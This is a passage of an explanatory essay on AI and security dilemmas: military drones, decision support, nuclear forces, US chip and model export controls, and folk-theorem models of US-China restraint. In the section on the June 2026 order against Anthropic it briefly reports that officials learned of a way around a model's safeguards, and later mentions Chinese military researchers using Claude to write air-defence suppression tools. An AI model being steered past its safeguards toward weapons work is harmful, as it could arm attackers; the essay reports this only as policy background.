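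The cycle of measure and countermeasure is much faster in the war in Ukraine. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers on both sides have added software that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. A defensive measure thus gave both sides more reason to hand control to machines. But two armies at war already intend to harm each other, so this example shows how fast the technology changes and provides little evidence of whether it would frighten states at peace.

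AI may well favour defence on land. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, the attacker wins by massing troops at a point the defender holds thinly. As both armies grow from a small size, breakthroughs at first get larger, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line, and crowding stops the attacker from massing more at one point. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost. If both sides had had twice the resources, Germany might have found no gap.

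Cheap drones can do some of the work of those extra troops by letting an army watch and strike along an entire front. In Ukraine they have made movement near the front extremely dangerous, which mostly hurts the side trying to advance. Yet on 1 June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked air bases far from the front, because Russia could not guard every base as closely as it guarded its lines. Both results fit the model, since drones help the defender if it can cover everything and otherwise help the attacker.

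Ships are harder to defend. Suppose ten missiles approach a warship, which fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. Each missile has a 9% chance of getting past both (0.3 × 0.3), so on average about one gets through. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, an average of nine get through. Increasing both sides' weapons in proportion therefore helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to form a solid wall, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they regard this as far from certain.

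If military AI shifts the advantage from defence to offence, the transition may be the most dangerous period. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they need large arsenals to deter attack and the wars that still occur are large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less costly.

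The strength of the security dilemma that drones create depends on their range and location, which outsiders can observe much more easily than software. Short-range drones that stay near a state's own coast or border resemble Jervis's forts and create a weak dilemma. Long-range drones that could strike ships and air bases in large numbers create a stronger one.

### Decision support and the pressure to act quickly

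Decision-support systems sift images, intercepted messages and reports, and suggest what to attack and how. They run on ordinary servers, and the same software may also plan fuel deliveries, so a rival can hardly see them. The Department of War's Agent Network project is one example.

The best-known example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is accurate, a person can be formally in charge but do little more than approve the software's output.

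Speed is the main reason to let software make more of the decisions. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines decide alone and the machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". If state A automates part of its targeting, state B's commanders have less time to react, so B automates too. A then loses its advantage, and people on both sides find it harder to follow the fighting, let alone stop it.

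Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma, and Chinese writers have imagined it ending in a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for humans to make the decisions. Stock markets have had a milder version of the problem. High-speed trading programs have contributed to sudden crashes, and regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator to impose a pause.

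Delegation also weakens *crisis stability*, the absence of pressure to strike first when war seems possible. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports an attack in one of every 500 alerts, and there are 100 alerts in a tense year. The chance of at least one false report is about 18%. If officers catch nine out of ten false reports before anyone acts, the chance that the state acts on one falls to about 2%. A state that removes the officers to save a few minutes gives up most of that protection. If its rival knows this, the rival has a further reason to strike first, before a false report triggers an attack.

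Haste in fielding new systems is a related danger. Militaries want reliable equipment, but they accept risks that civilian institutions would not. Scharre notes that accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the V-22 aircraft's development programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Department of War's goal of using new commercial models within 30 days of release leaves little time for testing under realistic conditions.

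The same technology could instead calm a crisis. If software cuts confirmation time from ten minutes to four, leaders have six more minutes to think, provided that nobody uses the saved time to attack sooner. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that advanced AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings, and that a long period of doubt about a rival's progress is more dangerous than the technology itself. She therefore sees merit in a faster, more open race. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed as the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is weakest on openness, because a state that thinks it is in a race has reasons to hide its progress.

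Official statements have done little to ease fears. In a December 2021 position paper submitted to United Nations talks on conventional weapons, China urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and warned of miscalculation and escalation. China gave up nothing by issuing the paper, so it is little evidence of China's motives. The American memorandum's claim that "speed wins" would do little to reassure readers in Beijing either.

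The dilemma over decision support is plausible but unproven. The reasoning is strong, but it is hard to point to a case in which the United States or China removed human approval because the other had done so. Secrecy around these systems might keep such a case from becoming public.

### Nuclear forces

A nuclear power feels safe from attack if some of its nuclear weapons would survive one. Submarines and mobile launchers survive by being hard to find, so a system that finds them is offensive, even if its owner built it to protect its own ships from attack submarines. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors. It could also speed up early warning and command, which carries the risk of false alarms already described, but with far higher stakes.

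In the 2025 collection, James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker would have to carry out an enormously complex operation that it could never test in practice, against an opponent that can use decoys, move at random, keep its command systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is only 35%. Even at 99% for each submarine, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one survives, possibly with enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

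Karl Mueller replies, in the same collection, that leaders act on what they believe. The defender does not know whether the attacker's figure is 30% or 99%, and fear that a rival is close to such a capability could prompt it to attack preventively. Europe's armies in 1914 also acted on a mistaken view of what their weapons could do. Less drastically, the defender could build more warheads or put them on higher alert, which would leave the rival less safe than before.

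Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025 damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But we can infer little from this about how a state would behave if it feared losing its entire nuclear force, because bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of such a force to hit, and Russia still had its submarines and missiles.

No public evidence shows that AI has made submarines or mobile launchers easy to find. The dilemma over nuclear forces is therefore unproven, though an error here would do far more harm than in any of the other cases.

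### Is it an arms race?

Scharre accepts that military AI creates a security dilemma but rejects the more popular label "arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires that competition between two or more rivals make their military spending grow abnormally fast. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition", which the organisation that learns to use AI best will win.

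Newer figures complicate this conclusion but do not overturn it. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The earlier $5 billion covers a different category, but if the two figures were comparable, spending would have grown by about 18% a year, well within Wallace's range. In any case, Wallace's test uses total military spending. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025. In January 2026 President Trump called for a US military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50% more than the year before. That increase would easily pass the threshold, but only for the United States, and most of the money would go to things other than AI.

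The security dilemma can be serious even when AI takes a low share of the budget. Scharre's figures measure effort rather than the effects that worry a rival, and software can have large effects for little money. Some military uses of AI can still be worthwhile despite the dilemma. Scharre takes from Charles Glaser the point that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring it from attack, and that the harm comes from how the rival responds. Budgets are a poor guide to that response, too. The American system that most alarmed Chinese officials in 2026 came from a private company, which developed it for sale.

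## Whether export controls on AI chips and models create a security dilemma

A state can also try to stay ahead by holding its rival back. Since 2022 the United States has limited China's compute through export controls, rules that forbid the sale of chips, chipmaking tools, computing services or models to named countries or require a license for it. Chinese officials call these controls containment, although American officials describe them as protection. China has responded with export controls of its own.

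### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive goods and decides which countries can buy them freely. A company that wants to ship a listed item to a restricted country needs a licence. The bureau almost always rejects applications under a "presumption of denial", but may approve those under "case-by-case" review. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutes that need a licence for American technology.

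The controls apply well beyond American territory. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, but they use American software and machines, so the *foreign direct product rule* lets the US government treat the chips as if they were American goods.

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the country had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips and of advanced chipmaking tools to the whole of China. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

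Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 the bureau changed its measure of performance to cover these chips, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. In December 2024 the bureau also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and put 140 more companies on the Entity List. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some models, the numbers that make up a trained model.

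### Reversals and licensed sales

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened export controls on AI chips. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20. In May, amid protests from industry and allies, it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In July it allowed H20 sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from them.

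At the end of September 2025, the bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Within two weeks, China announced much tighter controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. The two presidents met in October and agreed to de-escalate. The Federal Register (2025), the American government's official journal, records that the bureau suspended the ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

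The biggest reversal came in late 2025, when Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running advanced models. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review from 15 January. The written conditions look strict. For any given chip, a seller can ship at most half as many units to China as to American customers, and it must show that American orders will not suffer. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users off the chips.

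After that, Beijing became the main obstacle. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Yet *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August Beijing began to admit the chips under its own import licences. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

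Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China in November, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, and its interim chief executive gave no reason for the halt (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). About 600,000 H200s were said to be sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That figure is uncertain, since $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. If it is roughly right, the stockpile had about seven times the computing power of Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia.

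### Rented compute and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can train a model by renting time on chips in Malaysia over the internet, and American law did not clearly treat that as an export.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents compute in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American officials suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, and Malaysia is also investigating. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's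 deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. It is not publicly known how many of those chips, if any, reached China.

The government responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule's text, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which was on 19 November 2026. Some news reports instead said that it took effect on 16 November, when the government released it.

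Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also covers those companies' overseas subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar speed to train its V3 model in 2024, so the rule would apply to much smaller projects.

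Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports. The rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

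### The order against Anthropic's models

For almost three weeks in June 2026, the US government also applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

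The two sides gave different reasons for the directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the method had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

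*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably used an "is informed" letter, a private order that takes effect at once. It had sent such letters about chip sales to China fairly regularly, but never one this broad (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). About two weeks after the directive, the department let some trusted partners use Mythos again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The restrictions were gone by 1 July (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

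The order cut off allies as completely as rivals, so it is weak evidence of a policy towards China. But it gave every foreign government a reason to worry about relying on American models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign buyers as a warning not to build their future on American AI.

### How denial differs from arming

Withholding chips makes a state safer only by weakening its rival. Buying a warship, by contrast, strengthens the state directly and makes its neighbour less safe as a side effect. Export controls therefore have no equivalent of Jervis's forts, which protect a state without threatening others. The closest is a narrow control, such as a ban on sales to weapons laboratories, that leaves the rest of the rival's economy alone.

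In other respects, denial is milder than arming, because export controls cannot be used to seize territory and a government can lift them in a day. In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) notes that scholars disagree about whether such controls are defensive, because they keep a valuable asset out of foreign hands, or offensive, because they damage another country's industry.

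Export controls create time pressure because they give a supplier leverage only while its rival depends on the supply. Once the rival starts building a replacement, the supplier has a reason to cut it off before losing that leverage, and the rival has a reason to stockpile and build faster in case the supplier does. The armies of 1914 felt a similar pressure to move first, though they had to decide within days rather than the years that chip suppliers have.

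The case that export controls have created a security dilemma rests on four premises:

1. The controls make China less safe, and do not only cost it trade.
2. Washington imposes them to protect itself, not to dominate.
3. China's answers make the United States less safe.
4. China would not have taken those steps anyway.

### What China loses besides trade

The US government's own reasons for the controls largely support the premise that they reduce China's security. In 2022 the Commerce Department said China's army had used supercomputers to improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The November 2026 rule adds cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption" to the list of dangers. If chips matter this much to China's military power, losing them weakens its defences as well as its capacity to attack, and Beijing is right to see that as a loss of security.

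But an army does not need many chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The People's Liberation Army could probably meet its most urgent needs from either source if it had priority.

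The shortage therefore falls mostly on the companies that train frontier models. China has only about a seventh as much compute as the United States. In an older industry this would be a commercial problem, but a country that cannot train a good model is more exposed to cyber attack. Dependence also makes China easier to coerce, since in a crisis Washington could threaten to stop whatever it still sells.

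The controls harm China's security, but less directly than a new missile would. Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that it does not see the shortage as an emergency. It would have brought them in if it feared that a lack of compute exposed it to imminent attack. It appears to fear long-term dependence more than having too few chips this year.

### Protection or dominance

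American officials have insisted that their aims are limited. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in November 2022 that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said in April 2023 that the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. One critic whom Kot quotes expected the economic damage to be "well out of proportion" to the military concerns that Washington had cited.

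Sullivan's formula fits the critics' view better. A policy of limited protection would name a level of Chinese capability that the United States could accept, but no level is low enough if the aim is the largest possible lead. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, the Chinese scholar Xiao argues that slowing competitors is becoming as important to Washington as staying ahead. The January 2026 rule on the H200 also refers to maintaining America's "technological superiority". But a government interested only in superiority would be unlikely to allow H200 sales to China. The arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China, so money was also a motive.

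Kot offers a reason why a government that cared only about security might still restrict exports to a whole country. Since the 1990s the United States had tried to approve technology for civilian buyers in China and refuse it to the army, which works only if officials can tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe looked to the technology to explain why this is difficult. Kot argues that the way a country organises its economy can also make it difficult, and examines two features of China's economy.

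- *State-business relations* are the degree to which private firms have to serve the state's aims. Outsiders can look at who owns a company, whether the Communist Party has an organisation inside it, whether the government holds special shares with veto rights, and how far the company relies on subsidies and cheap loans. The more influence the state has, the more easily it can make a firm hand over technology.
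- *Civil-military integration* is the degree to which the civilian and defence industries share technology, people and factories. The signs include a national strategy for combining them, laws that open military contracts to civilian firms, and civilian companies that began as parts of the defence industry.

Kot argues that both have become closer under Xi Jinping, and that American officials lost confidence that a chip sold to a civilian company would stay with that company. Blocking companies one by one did not work, because a new firm with a different name could take over the orders. Officials therefore restricted the whole country instead of particular buyers. On this account, fear and poor information led to the broad controls, as security dilemma theory would predict.

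The thesis makes the security motive believable but cannot show that it was the main one. It relies on a single case, as Kot acknowledges, and China's growing power could have made Washington stricter however Chinese companies were structured. The argument also does not easily explain why Washington later went back to judging H200 buyers one at a time, since nothing suggests that Chinese firms became easier to separate from the state between 2022 and January 2026. Lobbying by Nvidia and the truce with Beijing explain that change better.

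Beijing also has trouble telling whether American companies are private or part of the state. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in China's. Xiao describes American technology firms as market actors that also work within a national security framework. In 2026, the American government first helped choose who could use Anthropic's Mythos 5, then ordered the company to cut off foreigners. These events would have given a Chinese official conflicting evidence about whether Anthropic was a private company or part of the American security state.

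The evidence on motives is therefore mixed. The United States imposed the controls in 2022 partly for security and partly to preserve its dominance, but by 2026 commercial and diplomatic goals had changed the policy's direction.

### What China's answers cost the United States

China's most damaging response has been to restrict mineral exports. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. In April 2025, mainly in response to American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and an F-35 fighter contains more than 400 kilograms of them.

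In October 2025, after the American ownership rule, China announced controls that went further. They were to cover foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a method much like that of the foreign direct product rule. Kot notes that China has also copied the American lists of suspect companies. China's response reduced American security because it threatened the supply of parts for weapons. Washington restored the supply by suspending its own rule, but was left without confidence that the supply was safe.

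China's domestic chips affect the United States more slowly. The table below compares two hypothetical futures, one where the United States allows unrestricted chip sales to China and one where it restricts them. The figures are units of new compute that China obtains in a year.

| | From the US | From Chinese factories | Total | Left if the US stops all sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, free sales | 25 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
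| Year 1, controls | 7 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Year 5, free sales | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Year 5, controls | 10 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

The controls succeed in both years, since China gets less compute than it would have without them. But by the fifth year they have also tripled the compute that China could still obtain after a complete break. The United States then faces a weaker rival in peacetime but has much less to threaten it with in a crisis. In reality, Chinese output is still far too small for this to have happened, and limits on chipmaking tools may keep it small.

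Smuggled chips and rented compute restore part of what the controls took from China, but they do not leave the United States worse off than it would have been without controls. Washington can also put pressure on the owner of a data centre that rents out compute, and on the owner's suppliers. This leverage is limited because a company that trains a model on rented compute can keep a copy after the rental ends.

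### What China would have done anyway

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, released the following year, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components. A second fund in 2019 raised about 204 billion yuan, 47% more than the first, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, 69% more than the second. The funds were growing quickly before the controls and grew somewhat faster after them. This comparison may understate American influence, because the United States had already acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei before the second fund was set up.

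The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than that of their government. For years Beijing had wanted them to buy Chinese chips, but they bought Nvidia's because those were better. Once the supply of Nvidia chips became unreliable, the companies had their own reason to help Huawei improve. James judged in August 2026 that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market.

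Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 has two possible explanations. China may always have meant to replace American chips and would have blocked them sooner or later, or the sudden ban on the H20 in April 2025 may have convinced it that any American supply could stop without warning. The pre-2022 plans support the first explanation and the reversals of 2025 support the second, and both are probably true to some extent. Either way, lifting the controls did not undo their effects, because a state that has already paid for its own factories out of fear of losing supply has little reason to close them when the threat recedes.

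The premise is easier to defend for minerals. China banned mineral exports one day after the American controls and imposed a second set of restrictions within two weeks of the ownership rule. This timing makes the measures look much more like responses than long-standing plans, although China already knew the tactic, having used rare earths as leverage against Japan in 2010.

### The argument for slowing China down

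Defenders of the controls can accept all this and still think the controls are worthwhile. If China wants to take Taiwan or push the United States out of Asia, its military plans do not depend on American restraint, and selling it better chips would only make those plans easier to carry out. This argument applies the deterrence model to an expansionist rival, and the tools for suppressing air defences that Chinese military researchers wrote with Claude give it some support.

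Export controls on AI have a Cold War precedent in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its partners denied advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Some companies evaded the controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery, which American officials believed had helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Few people would conclude that the West should have sold such machines openly. But the Soviet Union traded little with the West and had few ways to retaliate, whereas China supplies minerals that American weapons need, so denying it technology is riskier.

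Some defenders of the controls also believe they could make AI safer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that if democracies had a clear lead, they could use part of it to understand how their models work before making them more powerful. A developer eight months ahead could stop for three months to test a dangerous model and keep a five-month lead, while a developer only two months ahead would fall behind. If the controls account for even half of an eight-month lead, they have provided four months for such work, which no treaty has done so far. This argument does not require China to be hostile, and it would hold even if every premise of the security dilemma were true.

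The weakness in this argument is that companies might not use a lead over China to work on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another, so a company that paused for three months might lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The Department of War adds to the pressure by rushing to field new AI models. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also benefits when its Chinese competitors are short of chips. Domestic rules or agreements would be needed to make companies use the lead to be more careful. Formal models produce conflicting results on whether larger leads make developers more careful, which affects what each side would expect to gain from mutual restraint.

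### Which controls fit the concept

The clash over the ownership rule in autumn 2025 comes closest to a security dilemma. Washington wanted to close a loophole in restrictions it justified on security grounds, the change threatened many Chinese companies at once, and China responded by endangering supplies for American weapons. The timing makes it unlikely that China would have acted then without the rule. But the two countries were also in a tariff dispute, so neither was reacting to the controls alone.

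The countrywide US controls on chips and chipmaking tools since October 2022 partly fit the security dilemma. They reduce China's security and have strengthened its desire to do without American technology. But China already had that desire, and if the United States is seeking the largest possible lead, that is ordinary rivalry over power, which reassurance from Beijing would not end. Bans on sales to weapons laboratories and known military buyers are also closer to ordinary rivalry. They weaken Chinese forces, but their purpose is clear and they pose little threat to the rest of China's economy.

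Washington licensed sales of the H200 mainly for commercial and bargaining reasons. The sales could also serve as a reward that Washington withdraws if China breaks an agreement, but how well this works depends on how much China values future supplies. The order against Anthropic arose from a dispute about its safeguards, and the effect on China was incidental.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is too new to have produced a clear Chinese response. Washington presented it as closing a gap in existing controls, and exempted recommendation systems in a modest attempt to spare civilian trade. But the rule restricts remote access, the form of Chinese compute over which the United States has the most influence. If Chinese companies move the work they do remotely to Huawei's chips at home, Washington will have given up some of that influence to slow them down.

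## The folk theorem and the conditions it places on cooperation

The United States and China repeatedly decide how fast to develop AI. In a single prisoner's dilemma where each gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, both race. If they expect to play again, each can make its future restraint depend on how the other behaves today. The *folk theorem* is, roughly, that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force it down to.

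In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) compared repetition to an enforcement mechanism because it can make players keep a bargain that would otherwise need a court. He had named the folk theorem in the 1970s. He told Hart (2005), in *An Interview with Robert Aumann*, that its authorship is as unclear as a folk song's because several people had the idea in the late 1950s and few thought it worth publishing. The economist Thomas Schelling had already described the intuition in 1956. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), he thought that many agreements hold only because a cheat would lose later agreements worth more than the gain from cheating. He added that the parties to a one-off bargain can create something like repetition by splitting it into stages.

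### Repetition and the discount factor

In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game, called the stage game, in every period, and each can see what the others did in earlier periods. A strategy must specify what a player does after every possible history of play. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) notes that even five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma give each player more than two billion strategies. In an arms competition, a period is the time a state needs to notice what its rival has done and respond, which might be a month or several years.

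The *discount factor*, written *δ*, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. If *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff in two periods is worth 2.43. A payoff of 3 in every period, starting now, is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*) in total, or 30.

The discount factor can reflect both a government's impatience and the probability that the game continues, an interpretation that Benoît and Krishna (1998) also mention in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*. A government that faces an election, for example, may care less about next year than about this one. To combine the two, we multiply them. If a government gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.9, and there is a 95% chance that the rivalry will still be going on, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. So a very patient government can still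 have a low discount factor if it thinks the game will probably end soon.

### How much the future has to count

The simplest way to make restraint last is a strategy called *grim trigger*: hold back until someone races, then race for ever. Suppose B follows it. If A holds back too, A gets 3 in every period. If A races, it gets 4 once and then 2 in every later period, because B will race from then on and A's best response is to keep racing. Restraint is at least as good for A when

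3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *δ*) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2*δ*, so

*δ* ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = ½

With a discount factor of 0.8, restraint is worth 15 to A and cheating 12, so A holds back. If the discount factor falls to 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.3, so A races.

The numerator, 4 − 3, is what a state gains by cheating once. The denominator is the sum of that gain and the loss in each later period, 3 − 2. In *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the same formula for any stage game, dividing the gain by the sum of the gain and the loss. States must therefore be more patient to sustain cooperation when cheating gains them more or the punishment is milder.

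### Which outcomes can last

Patient states can sustain other arrangements besides permanent restraint, and game theorists use two definitions to describe them. A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if the states can reach it by mixing the four outcomes in the table, for instance by taking turns. A state's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. The worst B can do to A is to race, and A's best response is to race too, so A's minmax payoff is 2, as is B's. Neither state will accept an average below 2 for long, because it can always get at least 2 by racing.

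On a graph with A's average payoff on one axis and B's on the other, the feasible pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0). The pairs that give both states at least 2 fill a smaller area with corners at (2, 2), (2, 3⅓), (3, 3) and (3⅓, 2). According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient states can sustain any point inside this smaller area.

Some of these arrangements are lopsided. Suppose both states hold back in three years out of four, and in the fourth A races while B still holds back. A then averages 3.25 and B only 2.25. A patient B would still accept this, because it would get only 2 if the arrangement collapsed. If the states instead take turns racing, the arrangement is even-handed, but each averages 2, the same as if both raced all the time.

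Repetition cannot rescue a deadlock, however patient the states are, because each can guarantee itself more by racing than mutual restraint would give it.

### Three versions of the theorem

In the original version of the folk theorem, if players discount the future little enough, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff can be achieved on average in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a short proof. Everyone plays the agreed actions, and if one player deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff forever. A patient player won't deviate, because it would lose more in future payoffs than it could gain in one period.

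But carrying out the threat may hurt the punisher. Aumann illustrates this with a game between Rowena and Colin. Each year Rowena either divides some money evenly, so that each gets 10, or takes 100 and leaves Colin with 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to punish her, and if he does, both get nothing. If Colin threatens to punish Rowena forever after one greedy division, being greedy would gain her 90 now and lose her 10 in every later year. She will therefore divide evenly as long as a dollar next year is worth at least 90 cents to her today. But if she is greedy anyway, Colin has no good reason to keep punishing her, because he would get nothing each year instead of 1.

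A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such bluffs, because its threats and promises would be worth carrying out at every point in the game. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) supplied strategies that pass this test. If the players are patient enough, these strategies can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The players threaten to return to that stage-game equilibrium for ever if anyone deviates. The threat is credible because nobody gains by departing alone from a Nash equilibrium. Grim trigger, which returns to mutual racing after a defection, is one example.

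Friedman's version makes threats believable, but in many games it covers fewer outcomes because the stage-game equilibrium gives players more than their minmax payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception, as Ray (2006) points out in *Repeated Games*, because mutual racing already holds both players to their minmax payoffs.

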